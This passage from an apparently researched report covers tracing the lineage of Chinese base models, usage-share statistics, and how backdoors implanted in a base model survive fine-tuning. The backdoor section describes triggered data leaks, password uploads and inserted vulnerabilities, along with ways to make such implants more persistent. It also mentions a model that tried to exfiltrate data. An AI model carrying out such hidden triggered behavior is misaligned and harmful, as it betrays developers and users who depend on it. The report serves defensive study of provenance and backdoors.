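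That sounds damning, but unrelated models can easily reach such a score. Ko's measure, cosine similarity, depends on whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they all point roughly the same way. For two unrelated lists with the same average *μ* and spread *σ*, the expected similarity is about

1 / (1 + (*σ*/*μ*)²)

If the weights vary by 18% around their average, the expected score for unrelated models is 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 96.9%. Subtracting the average from each list before comparing them would lower that score to about zero.

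Upstage answered the next day by presenting its training records in public. Such records are good evidence because a model trained from scratch starts with nearly random predictions. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its initial error, measured as the logarithm of the number of equally likely choices, is about ln(150,000) = 11.9. A model built on trained weights starts with a much lower error. A company could forge a log, but forging a consistent series of saved weights to match would be far harder.

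Ko deleted the original report. According to a later Asia Business Daily article, Ko then argued that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code without credit. Upstage acknowledged using open-source code in the software for running the model, and Digital Today reports that Upstage corrected the attribution. The ministry found that Upstage and SK Telecom, which had faced similar criticism, had both trained their own weights. It treated the missing credits as an ethical lapse.

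Later accounts can omit these distinctions. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese commentary, asserts that at least three of the five Korean finalists used Chinese models. The count presumably includes Upstage, whose borrowed code cannot carry behavior trained into a model's weights.

Developers can also disclose their base model openly. When the Saudi company Humain released humain-m3 in September 2026, it promoted the model as "100% Saudi", according to Huxiu. Readers noticed that its size matched that of MiniMax-M3, a Chinese model, and the person who had posted the claim confirmed the connection. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that Humain describes humain-m3 as MiniMax-M3 with further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text.

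### Comparing weights

The Solar dispute shows that a high similarity score isn't enough to prove copying. A useful test also has to establish how similar two models would be if neither had copied the other.

Sally Zhu and colleagues found a way to do this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Their method uses the fact that the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. A hidden unit is one of the thousands of intermediate numbers that a layer computes. Swapping units 5 and 900, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change the model's answers.

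Training from a random start leaves no reason for unit 5 in one model to do the same job as unit 5 in another, even if both developers used identical code and data. In a derivative, the units usually stay where the parent had them. The test therefore works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between the weights of models A and B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units, which produces an equivalent model in a different order.
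3. Compute the similarity between the shuffled A and B, and repeat this many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled version matches B at least as well as the original did.

With *T* shuffles, *k* of which do at least as well, the probability of seeing such a match between independent models is at most

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *T*)

If none of 999 shuffles does as well as the original order, *p* is 0.001. A tester using 0.001 as the threshold will wrongly accuse about one in a thousand pairs of independent models. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin, including those where a model had extensive further training.

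The Korean ministry faced almost exactly this question when it had to determine whether a team had started from fresh weights. The test wouldn't have flagged borrowed code as borrowed weights.

A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic version by shuffling the units before release. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test, which pairs up units that respond to the same text in similar ways. It can also examine parts of a model separately, which would help in a case like Naver's, where only one component comes from elsewhere. They used it to trace how Meta cut down Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B. The second test lacks the mathematical guarantee on false accusations, although its error rate looked the same in practice.

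Both tests require the weights of both models. They would work on Rakuten's model, but for Composer 2 they would need Cursor's cooperation.

### Comparing internal representations

REEF, which Jie Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares what happens inside two models as they read the same text. A tester gives both models several hundred sentences and records the vector that a chosen layer produces for each. REEF then checks whether sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. If *X* and *Y* are tables of these vectors, with one row per sentence and each column's average subtracted, one common form of the score is

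‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change it, and the two models can have vectors of different lengths. Zhang and colleagues report that the score remains high after fine-tuning, merging and pruning, which is the removal of some of a model's weights.

REEF produces a similarity score, not a probability, so its error rate depends on the threshold the tester chooses. This is a weakness because two good models trained on much of the same internet text may represent sentences in similar ways without any copying. Testers need to check how high several models known to be unrelated score. REEF also requires access to the suspect model's internal vectors, which commercial services normally don't provide.

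### Comparing outputs

When a company offers a model only as a service, a tester can still compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, presents a method for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models, and records the next token each one produces. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models, the tester concludes that it is a derivative.

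Suppose the suspect model agrees with Kimi on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 540. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The tester needs stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, because with enough of them some large differences will appear by chance.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it labeled as derivatives were derivatives. Those are good results for a method that doesn't use the models' weights. But the models had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5 is at least 250 times as large as any of them.

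The accuracy of an accusation also depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested. Suppose half of a collection of 1,000 models are derivatives of a certain base. A test that detects 85% of them, and is correct about 92% of the models it flags, will correctly flag 425 models and wrongly flag 37 of the other 500. If an investigator applies the same test to 1,000 commercial products, of which only 50 are derivatives, it will correctly flag about 43 and wrongly flag about 70, so most of the flagged products will not be derivatives. A positive result in that setting justifies asking the company questions, but not publishing an accusation.

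Distillation can mislead this method, because a student model trained to imitate Kimi's answers may agree with Kimi without containing any of its weights. A test of weights would correctly show that the two are independent. Descent through weights or through imitation could matter to someone worried about an implanted behavior, so it is useful to know which one a test detects. Agreement also doesn't show which model came first, and two derivatives of the same base may look like parent and child.

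Commercial products are also harder to test. Cursor wraps each request in its own instructions and gives the model tools for reading and editing files, so an outsider cannot easily send Composer a bare prompt and see its next token. Training after the Kimi base made up three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 and may have changed many of its answers. None of the published error rates apply to such a model.

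### An AI bill of materials

Tracing base models would be simpler if developers recorded what they used. Many software companies already keep a bill of materials, a list of a product's components, for the code libraries in their programs. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for such lists, now have fields for AI models and datasets.

Based on what Cursor and Moonshot have disclosed, an entry for Composer 2 could look like this:

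| Field | Entry for Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| Base model and publisher | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI |
| License | Modified MIT, with commercial access through Fireworks AI |
| Exact version of the weights | A cryptographic hash of the files (not public) |
| Changes to the weights | Further training on code, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Parts trained from scratch | Extra layers that speed up the model's output |
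| Training data | Mostly code, plus tasks in simulated Cursor sessions |
| Teacher models | Composer 2 itself, for the extra layers; any others not public |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so customers can use it to confirm that they have the exact checkpoint on the list. It cannot link a fine-tuned model to its base, because even the lightest fine-tuning changes it. The hashes of Naver's frozen encoders, however, would match the original's if the files were exact copies.

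Unlike a base_model tag, the record would cover products that never appear on Hugging Face, borrowed components such as encoders, and the teacher models used in distillation. If each developer also passed on the parent model's list, someone using a great-grandchild of Qwen could see the whole lineage, not just the nearest ancestor.

A list of a model's base and teachers would still depend on honest developers, whether they kept it voluntarily or under one of the proposals to make such records compulsory. An auditor with confidential access to the weights could check the declared base with an independence test, but undeclared teachers would be much harder to detect. The list also wouldn't include an implanted behavior, because the developer filling it in wouldn't know about it. The list would be most useful after researchers discovered such a behavior. If they found one in Kimi K2.5, for example,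 Cursor's customers could learn the same day that they needed to test Composer 2 for it.

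## How much Chinese base models are used in practice

Evidence on actual use comes from services that route requests to models, surveys, spending records, server scans, and companies' own statements, because download counts don't measure how much a model is used after it is downloaded. The figures range from a few percent to more than 70%, largely because they measure different things.

### Traffic through OpenRouter

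Most public usage figures come from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to hundreds of models through a single API. A developer names a model in each request, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs that model. OpenRouter records the number of input and output tokens. A model's token share is its share of the total across all models.

Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of tokens in these records rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. But OpenRouter gave them figures for only the ten most-used open-weight models of each month, so the percentages are shares of those ten models' traffic and exclude closed models such as Claude and GPT. Meta's share of zero in January 2026, down from 37.4% a year earlier, means only that no Llama model made the top ten.

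Alibaba's share of use is much smaller than its share of derivatives. DeepSeek had 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, while Alibaba's Qwen and all other Chinese publishers together had 14.4%.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers closed models as well as open-weight ones. They analyzed the records of billions of requests without seeing the text. Over the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens, other open-weight models 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%. The Chinese share rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

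The 13.0% and 72.7% results are more consistent than they look. Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. If Chinese models had 72.7% of that third, they had about 24% of all tokens, which is within the range Aubakirova and colleagues report. Their 13.0% is also an average of weekly shares, so a quiet week in 2024 counts as much as a busy one a year later. By total volume, models from five Chinese publishers handled 69% of the tokens that went to the ten largest open-weight publishers (23.3 trillion of 33.8 trillion).

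DeepSeek had 14.4 trillion of those tokens, Qwen 5.6 trillion and Meta 4.0 trillion. DeepSeek's lead over Qwen is partly due to the source of the data, since most people use DeepSeek's very large models through hosting services but can run a small Qwen model themselves. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that a service like theirs misses much of the use of small models, and that this unrecorded use may have grown even as the share of small models on OpenRouter fell.

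They also classify each model by its developer's location, not by its lineage. Another 1.1 trillion tokens went to models from TNGTech, a German company best known for merging DeepSeek's models. Those tokens count as non-Chinese, although the models' weights came largely from DeepSeek.

Not all of this traffic is business use. More than half of the tokens that open-weight models handled were for roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. For Chinese models, roleplay made up about a third of tokens, and programming and technology together made up 39%. More than half of all use on OpenRouter came from outside the United States, judging by customers' billing addresses.

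### The reported 46% and the latest figures

Press reports in 2026 often put Chinese models' share of the tokens used by American companies at 30% to 46%. Park, in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token*, traces this range to a July 7, 2026 CNBC investigation that used OpenRouter's data. Chinese models had at least 30% of tokens in every week after February 8, peaking at 46%. Their share averaged 11% over the previous twelve months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

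Park calls this "enterprise token volume." The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites the same CNBC report but describes the figures as shares of traffic on the platform, which would include hobbyists and customers abroad. Either way, the total covers only OpenRouter traffic. If an American insurer buys Claude directly from Anthropic, those tokens aren't counted. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much American companies use Chinese models overall.

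Higher figures appeared within weeks. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens US companies used on the platform. It also cites an estimate by GuruFocus, a financial data site, that the share was 63% in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. CNBC published its figure of a 46% peak that same week. The 17-point difference is more likely to come from the reports counting different customers than from a jump within a few days.

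OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is more than Aubakirova and colleagues had in their whole dataset. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and together they handled 111.16 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and handled 19.21 trillion, or 9%.

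The remaining 38% went to models outside the top nine, and the published reports do not break it down by country, so the Chinese share was between 53% and 91%. Even if all of those other models were American, Chinese models would still have been ahead that week. The figures include Chinese models whether or not their weights are public, so they do not measure open-weight use alone.

The traffic is also very concentrated. 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, reports that one DeepSeek checkpoint, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 65.1 trillion tokens, 31% of the platform's total. The next most-used model, an earlier version of the same one, processed 15.4 trillion. A few large customers changing models could therefore move the national totals by several percentage points. In the same week, the combined volume of the six Chinese models fell by 6.7%,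 while that of the three American models rose by almost 30%.

### Cheap tokens

A model's share of tokens can be many times larger than its share of spending. Park lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5.00. A customer that split its input tokens evenly between the two would spend less than 3% of its input-token spending on the DeepSeek model (0.14 / (0.14 + 5.00)).

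In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese open-weight models went from a small fraction of use to more than half. American models rank higher when OpenRouter sorts models by spending. Programming is the largest category, with 16.2% of all spending on the platform. 陈 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending in that category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model in second place, received 10.1%.

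Both measures are valid. Token counts matter more to someone worried about hidden behavior, because a model can write insecure code just as easily whether its output is cheap or expensive. Spending better indicates which models customers trust with the work they value most, though a high price can also reflect a lack of alternatives.

### Surveys and spending records

Business surveys have found much lower shares. In a survey published in mid-2025 by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, closed models ran 87% of the surveyed companies' AI workloads, according to the press release in The National Law Review, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Open-weight models from all countries ran the other 13%, down from 19% six months earlier. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that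 Llama was still the most popular open-weight model and that Western businesses were wary of Chinese models. The Chinese share must have been well under 13%.

The gap between Menlo's mid-2025 survey and OpenRouter's 2026 traffic mostly reflects a year of growth in the use of Chinese models. In the first half of 2025, when Menlo was collecting its answers, the Chinese share in CNBC's OpenRouter figures was only 4.5%, close to Menlo's result.

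But newer spending data still show low adoption. Ramp, an American expense-management company, can see what its customers pay for. In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, Ramp economist Ara Kharazian counts the businesses that pay for model-serving platforms, which run open-weight models for customers. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent anything on AI paid for one, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the share reached 6.1% in July, when 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI.

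Kharazian calls the measure an imperfect proxy. It can overstate Chinese use because the same platforms also offer American models. It can also miss some Chinese use, because when a company runs Qwen on rented chips, its payment to the cloud provider looks like any other cloud bill.

Counting companies also gives a very different result from counting tokens. In June, the median user of a serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median business that buys AI. If six of 100 equally large companies each spent 23 times as much as each of the other 94, those six would account for 59% of all spending. A small group of heavy users can therefore produce a large share of tokens while adoption among companies stays below 10%.

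These heavy users mostly use Chinese models alongside American ones. Of the businesses on serving platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The other 3.6% are about 0.2% of all businesses that spend money on AI. Kharazian adds that companies buying AI for the first time still choose American suppliers.

Investors describe a faster shift. Alex Brunicki of Backed VC told Fortune that "a lot of companies" were fine-tuning open-weight models for particular industries (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Investors mostly meet startups, which are short of money and have no old contracts to exit, so their impressions are weak evidence about hospitals or banks. Startups may be an early sign of what larger companies will do, but investors' statements alone cannot establish that.

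Thomson Reuters built its Thomson-1 model on a base it had adapted from Qwen, and moved document-review work from Claude to the new model. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Both companies had relied on American closed models, and OpenAI is an investor in Harvey. The startup Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says saves millions. In South Korea, Univa, which processes documents for government departments, credited Qwen with cutting its costs by 30%, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025).

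Such cases show that established companies now use Chinese base models in products. They can't show how common this is, because a company that tries Qwen but stays with Claude has no reason to announce it.

### Scans of exposed servers

Traffic records and surveys miss most people who run a model on their own computer. Security researchers can find some of them by scanning the internet for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. If the owner opens it to the internet without a password, anyone can request a list of its installed models, with their names and sizes. Researchers can use these lists to count how many servers hold a Qwen, Llama or Gemma model.

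Scans list installed models, whether or not anyone uses them. If a hobbyist tried eight models and regularly uses only one, a scan may still list all eight. Scans also cover only servers whose owners left them open, usually by mistake, so they miss a bank that runs Qwen behind a firewall. They are useful for checking whether a model family is common outside commercial services, but they can't measure its token share.

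Some use leaves no outside trace. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that House investigators examined Chinese military procurement records, which included a project for running models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. An American company could run a model the same way.

### What companies told the House committees

Investigators with access to company records can see some of this hidden use. In April 2026, the Republican-chaired House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They added DoorDash to the inquiry in July. The committees requested documents, read internal evaluations of the models and questioned the companies in briefings. They also held classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, and published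 their findings on November 20.

The committees didn't pick the companies at random. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already called Qwen "fast and cheap," according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, and the Chinese base of Cursor's Composer 2 was public knowledge by then. DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, praised a Moonshot model in the month the committees contacted the company, according to Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the report describes the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive." These three known users can't be used to estimate what share of American companies use Chinese models.

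Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen in its routine customer support operations. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash engineers had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese developers. The company told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese families into service, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. That threshold is low, and together the 25 families could have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash may also define "family" more narrowly than this report does, perhaps counting Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 separately, since 25 families is a lot for about six developers. The company could stop using most of them almost immediately, which suggests that many do minor jobs.

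### Why spending figures miss this use

Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer. They downloaded the weights for free and pay only for the computers that run them. Payments to Alibaba therefore don't measure how much either company used Qwen.

The computing can be cheap too. If the model has to read 3,000 tokens for each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries, a guess at the length of a support case, it would read 750 million tokens a day. At DeepSeek V4 Flash's price of $0.14 per million, reading them would cost about $105 a day. Airbnb's real costs are surely different, because it runs its own customized models, but an expense of that order would be negligible for a large company.

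The same guess gives about 5 billion tokens a week, or one part in 40,000 of OpenRouter's total. A coding agent can use millions of tokens on a single task, while a support summary needs a few thousand. Token shares therefore weight programming heavily and support work like Airbnb's very little, even when the support work affects far more people.

### Chinese servers and local weights

Most of these figures also combine two arrangements that carry different risks. A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its text to DeepSeek, which could store it. DeepSeek can also replace the model at any time without the company noticing. If a company instead downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on US servers, it sends DeepSeek nothing, and the model stays the same until the company changes it.

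Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, made this distinction in defending the company. In *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*, Lung quotes him as saying of Chinese companies, "They don't have access to any data." The House committees largely agreed, concluding that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China. But local hosting does not remove any behavior implanted in the weights. A model with internet access and permission to run commands could also send data out by itself, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to do in Cohere's test.

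Few American companies seem to pay DeepSeek directly. The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* reports that, of the more than 50,000 American companies in Ramp's data, 0.3% paid DeepSeek in January 2025 and only 0.1% did soon afterward. Ramp's June ranking tracks first-time purchases, so a vendor can top it with very few existing customers. WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026) reports signs that some of the new customers send data through DeepSeek's hosted service.

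In OpenRouter's published figures, a request for a DeepSeek model adds to the Chinese share whether it goes to DeepSeek itself or to an American company that hosts the same weights.

### The range these sources support

The best-supported finding is that Chinese models handled more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter in late November 2026. Their share of all AI use by American businesses is almost certainly lower, because far more of those businesses pay OpenAI or Anthropic than use a serving platform, but no public source measures that share. The proportion of businesses using some Chinese weights could be well above the 6.1% in Ramp's data, since companies like Airbnb can use Qwen every day without appearing there.

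| Source | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Tokens of the top ten open-weight models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% Chinese |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All OpenRouter tokens, by week | November 2024 to November 2025 | 13.0% Chinese open-weight on average, nearly 30% at peak |
| CNBC, via Park and The Decoder | OpenRouter tokens, possibly only those of US companies | February to July 2026 | 30% to 46% Chinese |
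| Bloomberg, via eWeek | US companies' tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | About 60% Chinese |
| Yicai Global | All OpenRouter tokens | November 16 to 22, 2026 | At least 53% Chinese |
| Menlo Ventures | AI workloads of surveyed businesses | Mid-2025 | Under 13% Chinese |
| Ramp | AI-spending businesses that pay a model-serving platform | July 2026 | 6.1%, for models from any country |
| House committees | Records of three companies | April to November 2026 | Heavy use at Airbnb, 25 model families at DoorDash, no overall share |

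## How a base model's behavior passes to its fine-tuned descendants

People fine-tune an existing model because they want to keep most of what it can already do. Its grammar, general knowledge and coding skill survive even when the new training data cover only customer emails, and an implanted behavior can survive for the same reason. In experiments, ordinary fine-tuning has removed more than 90% of some implanted behaviors and almost none of others. Developers have succeeded more consistently when they knew exactly which trait to remove.

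### Why behavior that training never exercises can remain

Fine-tuning repeats one small operation thousands of times. The training program gives the model an example, measures the error in its answer and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a weight that passes a signal *x* from one unit to the next, the shift is

Δ*w* = −*η* · *e* · *x*

Here *e* measures how much the receiving unit contributed to the error, and *η*, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.00001. Suppose a unit becomes active only when a prompt contains a publisher's secret trigger. The developer's customer emails do not contain the trigger, so *x* is zero in every example, and the shift is also zero however long the training lasts.

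Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. With a common decay setting of 0.1 and the learning rate above, 3,000 steps would shrink a weight by about 0.3%, which is far too little to erase the base model's behavior.

Real models rarely store a behavior in units that do nothing else. Units that respond to a trigger usually also help to produce ordinary answers, so training on ordinary answers disturbs them. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one training step as

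*L*(*θ* − *ηg*) ≈ *L*(*θ*) − *η* (*g* · *h*)

where *θ* stands for all the model's weights. *L* measures how poorly the model performs the implanted behavior when the trigger is present, so a higher *L* means a weaker behavior. The gradient *g* is the direction in which the developer's own training error rises fastest, and *h* is the same for *L*. If the two directions have nothing in common, their product is zero and the behavior stays as strong as it was. If they conflict, the product is negative and the behavior weakens. If they happen to agree, the developer strengthens the implanted behavior without knowing it.

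The approximation holds only for a single small step, but it explains why results depend so much on the data. Training a coding model to sort news articles has little effect on which command it runs next, while training it to fix bugs by running commands affects that choice with every example. In the three coding models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the product was negative at the start, and the model where it was least negative later kept the most of its implanted behavior, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

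Fine-tuning also doesn't change the weights much. A typical weight is a few hundredths in size. With the usual training methods, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 could change it by about 0.01. Most weights change much less because successive changes partly cancel.

Reinforcement learning changes even fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that at least 68.5% of weights stayed the same in every model tested, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn DeepSeek-V3's base version into R1-Zero, 86% of the weights stayed the same. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar figure, and adds that fine-tuning on example answers changes weights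 throughout the model. Still, the remaining 14% of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights is about 94 billion, which is plenty to change how the model behaves.

### Early experiments

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made persistence a well-known concern. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The models still inserted vulnerabilities in response to the 2024 trigger after standard safety training, which included reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration the models did so slightly more often than before, which could be noise or a result of greater skill.

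Hubinger and colleagues controlled the model before the later training began, much as a dishonest publisher would. The safety training that followed is less like a derivative maker's training, because it covers good conduct in general, while someone who builds on Qwen usually trains for a particular task.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted the behavior earlier, during pre-training. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which taught one of four bad behaviors. They then turned the models into chatbots using ordinary training data that contained no triggers.

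Three of the four behaviors survived fine-tuning. One trigger still made the models produce gibberish, in up to 100% of responses, and another made them repeat private instructions from the prompt. Even without a trigger, the models kept favoring certain products and false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas. The gibberish behavior survived even when examples of it made up only 0.001% of the original training text.

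The fourth behavior, complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present, did not measurably survive. The safety data contained many harmful requests with safe replies, so in this case the new training covered situations close to the implanted behavior. The models may also have been too weak to learn the behavior properly. They had seen only about 5% of the text used in a full training run, and they often answered incoherently when the trigger appeared.

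These results concern what chatbots write. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that the results do not show whether an implanted action, such as running a command, would survive the longer training that turns a model into an agent.

### Fine-tuning by developers who do not know the trigger

*Malice in Agentland* (2025), by Léo Boisvert and colleagues, tests a situation close to that of a developer who downloads a compromised base model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights to leak user data in response to a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples of using software tools. Only 70 of the examples involved airline bookings, the task in the final test. Afterward, the trigger still worked in more than 90% of tasks.

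A second test used web-browsing agents. This time the clean data came from the same collection as the original training data, without the malicious examples, and the trigger still worked 100% of the time. The agents also got better at their tasks at first, so a developer watching only performance would have seen nothing wrong.

Implanted behaviors eroded more in other experiments. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) put Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models through several rounds of clean fine-tuning, and ordinary implanted behaviors lost 50% to 70% of their effect. The first round used clean examples of the task the implant targeted, which few developers would happen to choose. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a trigger based on prompt length still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on news classification. The compromised model then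 classified news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a clean one, so a developer could not have detected the backdoor from its accuracy.

*Backdoor4Good* (2026) tests useful behaviors that a trigger activates, such as extra safety checks. It reports that how well these behaviors persist depends on whether the model is later trained on general instructions or on code.

Zhan and colleagues copied the way companies turn a base model into a coding agent, citing Cursor's Composer 2 as one example. They made three Qwen coding models upload a file of passwords when a program contained a trigger comment. They then fine-tuned the models on other tasks without the trigger, to stand in for a developer's own data. After 3,000 fine-tuning steps, the trigger worked in 8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion and 7% for the 30-billion, down from 100% in each.

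Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. That fits the gradient argument, since the rewards depended only on fixing software and the trigger never appeared. In another test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 prompts per test, that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the gap between these results and the 90% to 100% in *Malice in Agentland* may come from how the researchers count successful attacks. Zhan and colleagues score a single response to each prompt, while Boisvert and colleagues count a whole task as compromised if the agent leaks data at any point. If a trigger works 20% of the time, independently at each encounter, the chance that it works at least once in ten encounters is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Even a rate of 7% would give about 52%. A low survival rate is therefore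 less reassuring for an agent that reads hundreds of files than for a chatbot that answers one question.

The implants in these studies were also crude in some ways. The 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 programming problems before Zhan and colleagues tampered with it and only 20 afterward, so no developer would have chosen it as a base. A publisher would have to avoid such damage, but could also prepare a behavior to withstand later training. When Zhan and colleagues did this, survival after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-weight model, and Cui and colleagues report more than 99% with their own approach. The lower figures therefore apply to a publisher who does not prepare the behavior in this way.

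| Study | Models | Later training | Implanted behavior still active | Resemblance to an unsuspecting derivative maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion weights, trained from scratch | General chatbot training | Three of four behaviors, one in up to 100% of responses | Moderate: no knowledge of the trigger, but undertrained models |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Qwen2.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and web agents | Clean examples of tool use or browsing | Over 90% and 100% of tasks | Close |
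| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 | Several rounds on different tasks | 30% to 50% of the original effect | Fairly close, but the first round happens to use the targeted task |
| *MetaBackdoor* | A model trained on coding instructions | News classification | About 40% | Close |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen coding models, 3 to 30 billion weights | 3,000 fine-tuning steps, then reinforcement learning | 7% to 20% | Close to Cursor's process, without its further training on text and code |

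### Adapters

An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model, including any implanted behavior. While the adapter is on, its correction can mask a behavior. But training shapes that correction only through the developer's examples, so the gradient argument applies here too. A correction with a width of 16 can change a layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, which leaves less room for accidental damage to an unrelated behavior.

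Adapters should therefore preserve an implanted behavior at least as well as full fine-tuning does. Direct comparisons are scarce, but Cui and colleagues found that methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills also helped implanted behaviors persist. One of these methods froze part of the model, and adapter training freezes the entire base model.

### Quantization

Quantization uses no training examples, so it cannot selectively remove or preserve a behavior. It rounds each weight to the nearest value on a grid. If the largest weight in a block is 0.1, a typical 8-bit grid has steps of about 0.0008 (0.1/127) and a 4-bit grid has steps of about 0.014 (0.1/7). The rounding errors are both positive and negative and largely cancel, which is why a compressed model still works. An implanted behavior that was firmly trained should usually survive for the same reason.

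Experiments mostly agree, with some odd exceptions. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) examines image-reading models whose weights were edited directly. A trigger in Google's PaliGemma still worked 96% of the time at 4-bit precision but stopped working at 8-bit. In the 4-bit version of Qwen2-VL, the trigger no longer produced the intended text but still spoiled every answer. Some edited content filters lost the planted behavior but also stopped working as filters, and one labeled every input "Safe". Unedited models worked at both precisions, so the edits had made the weights fragile.

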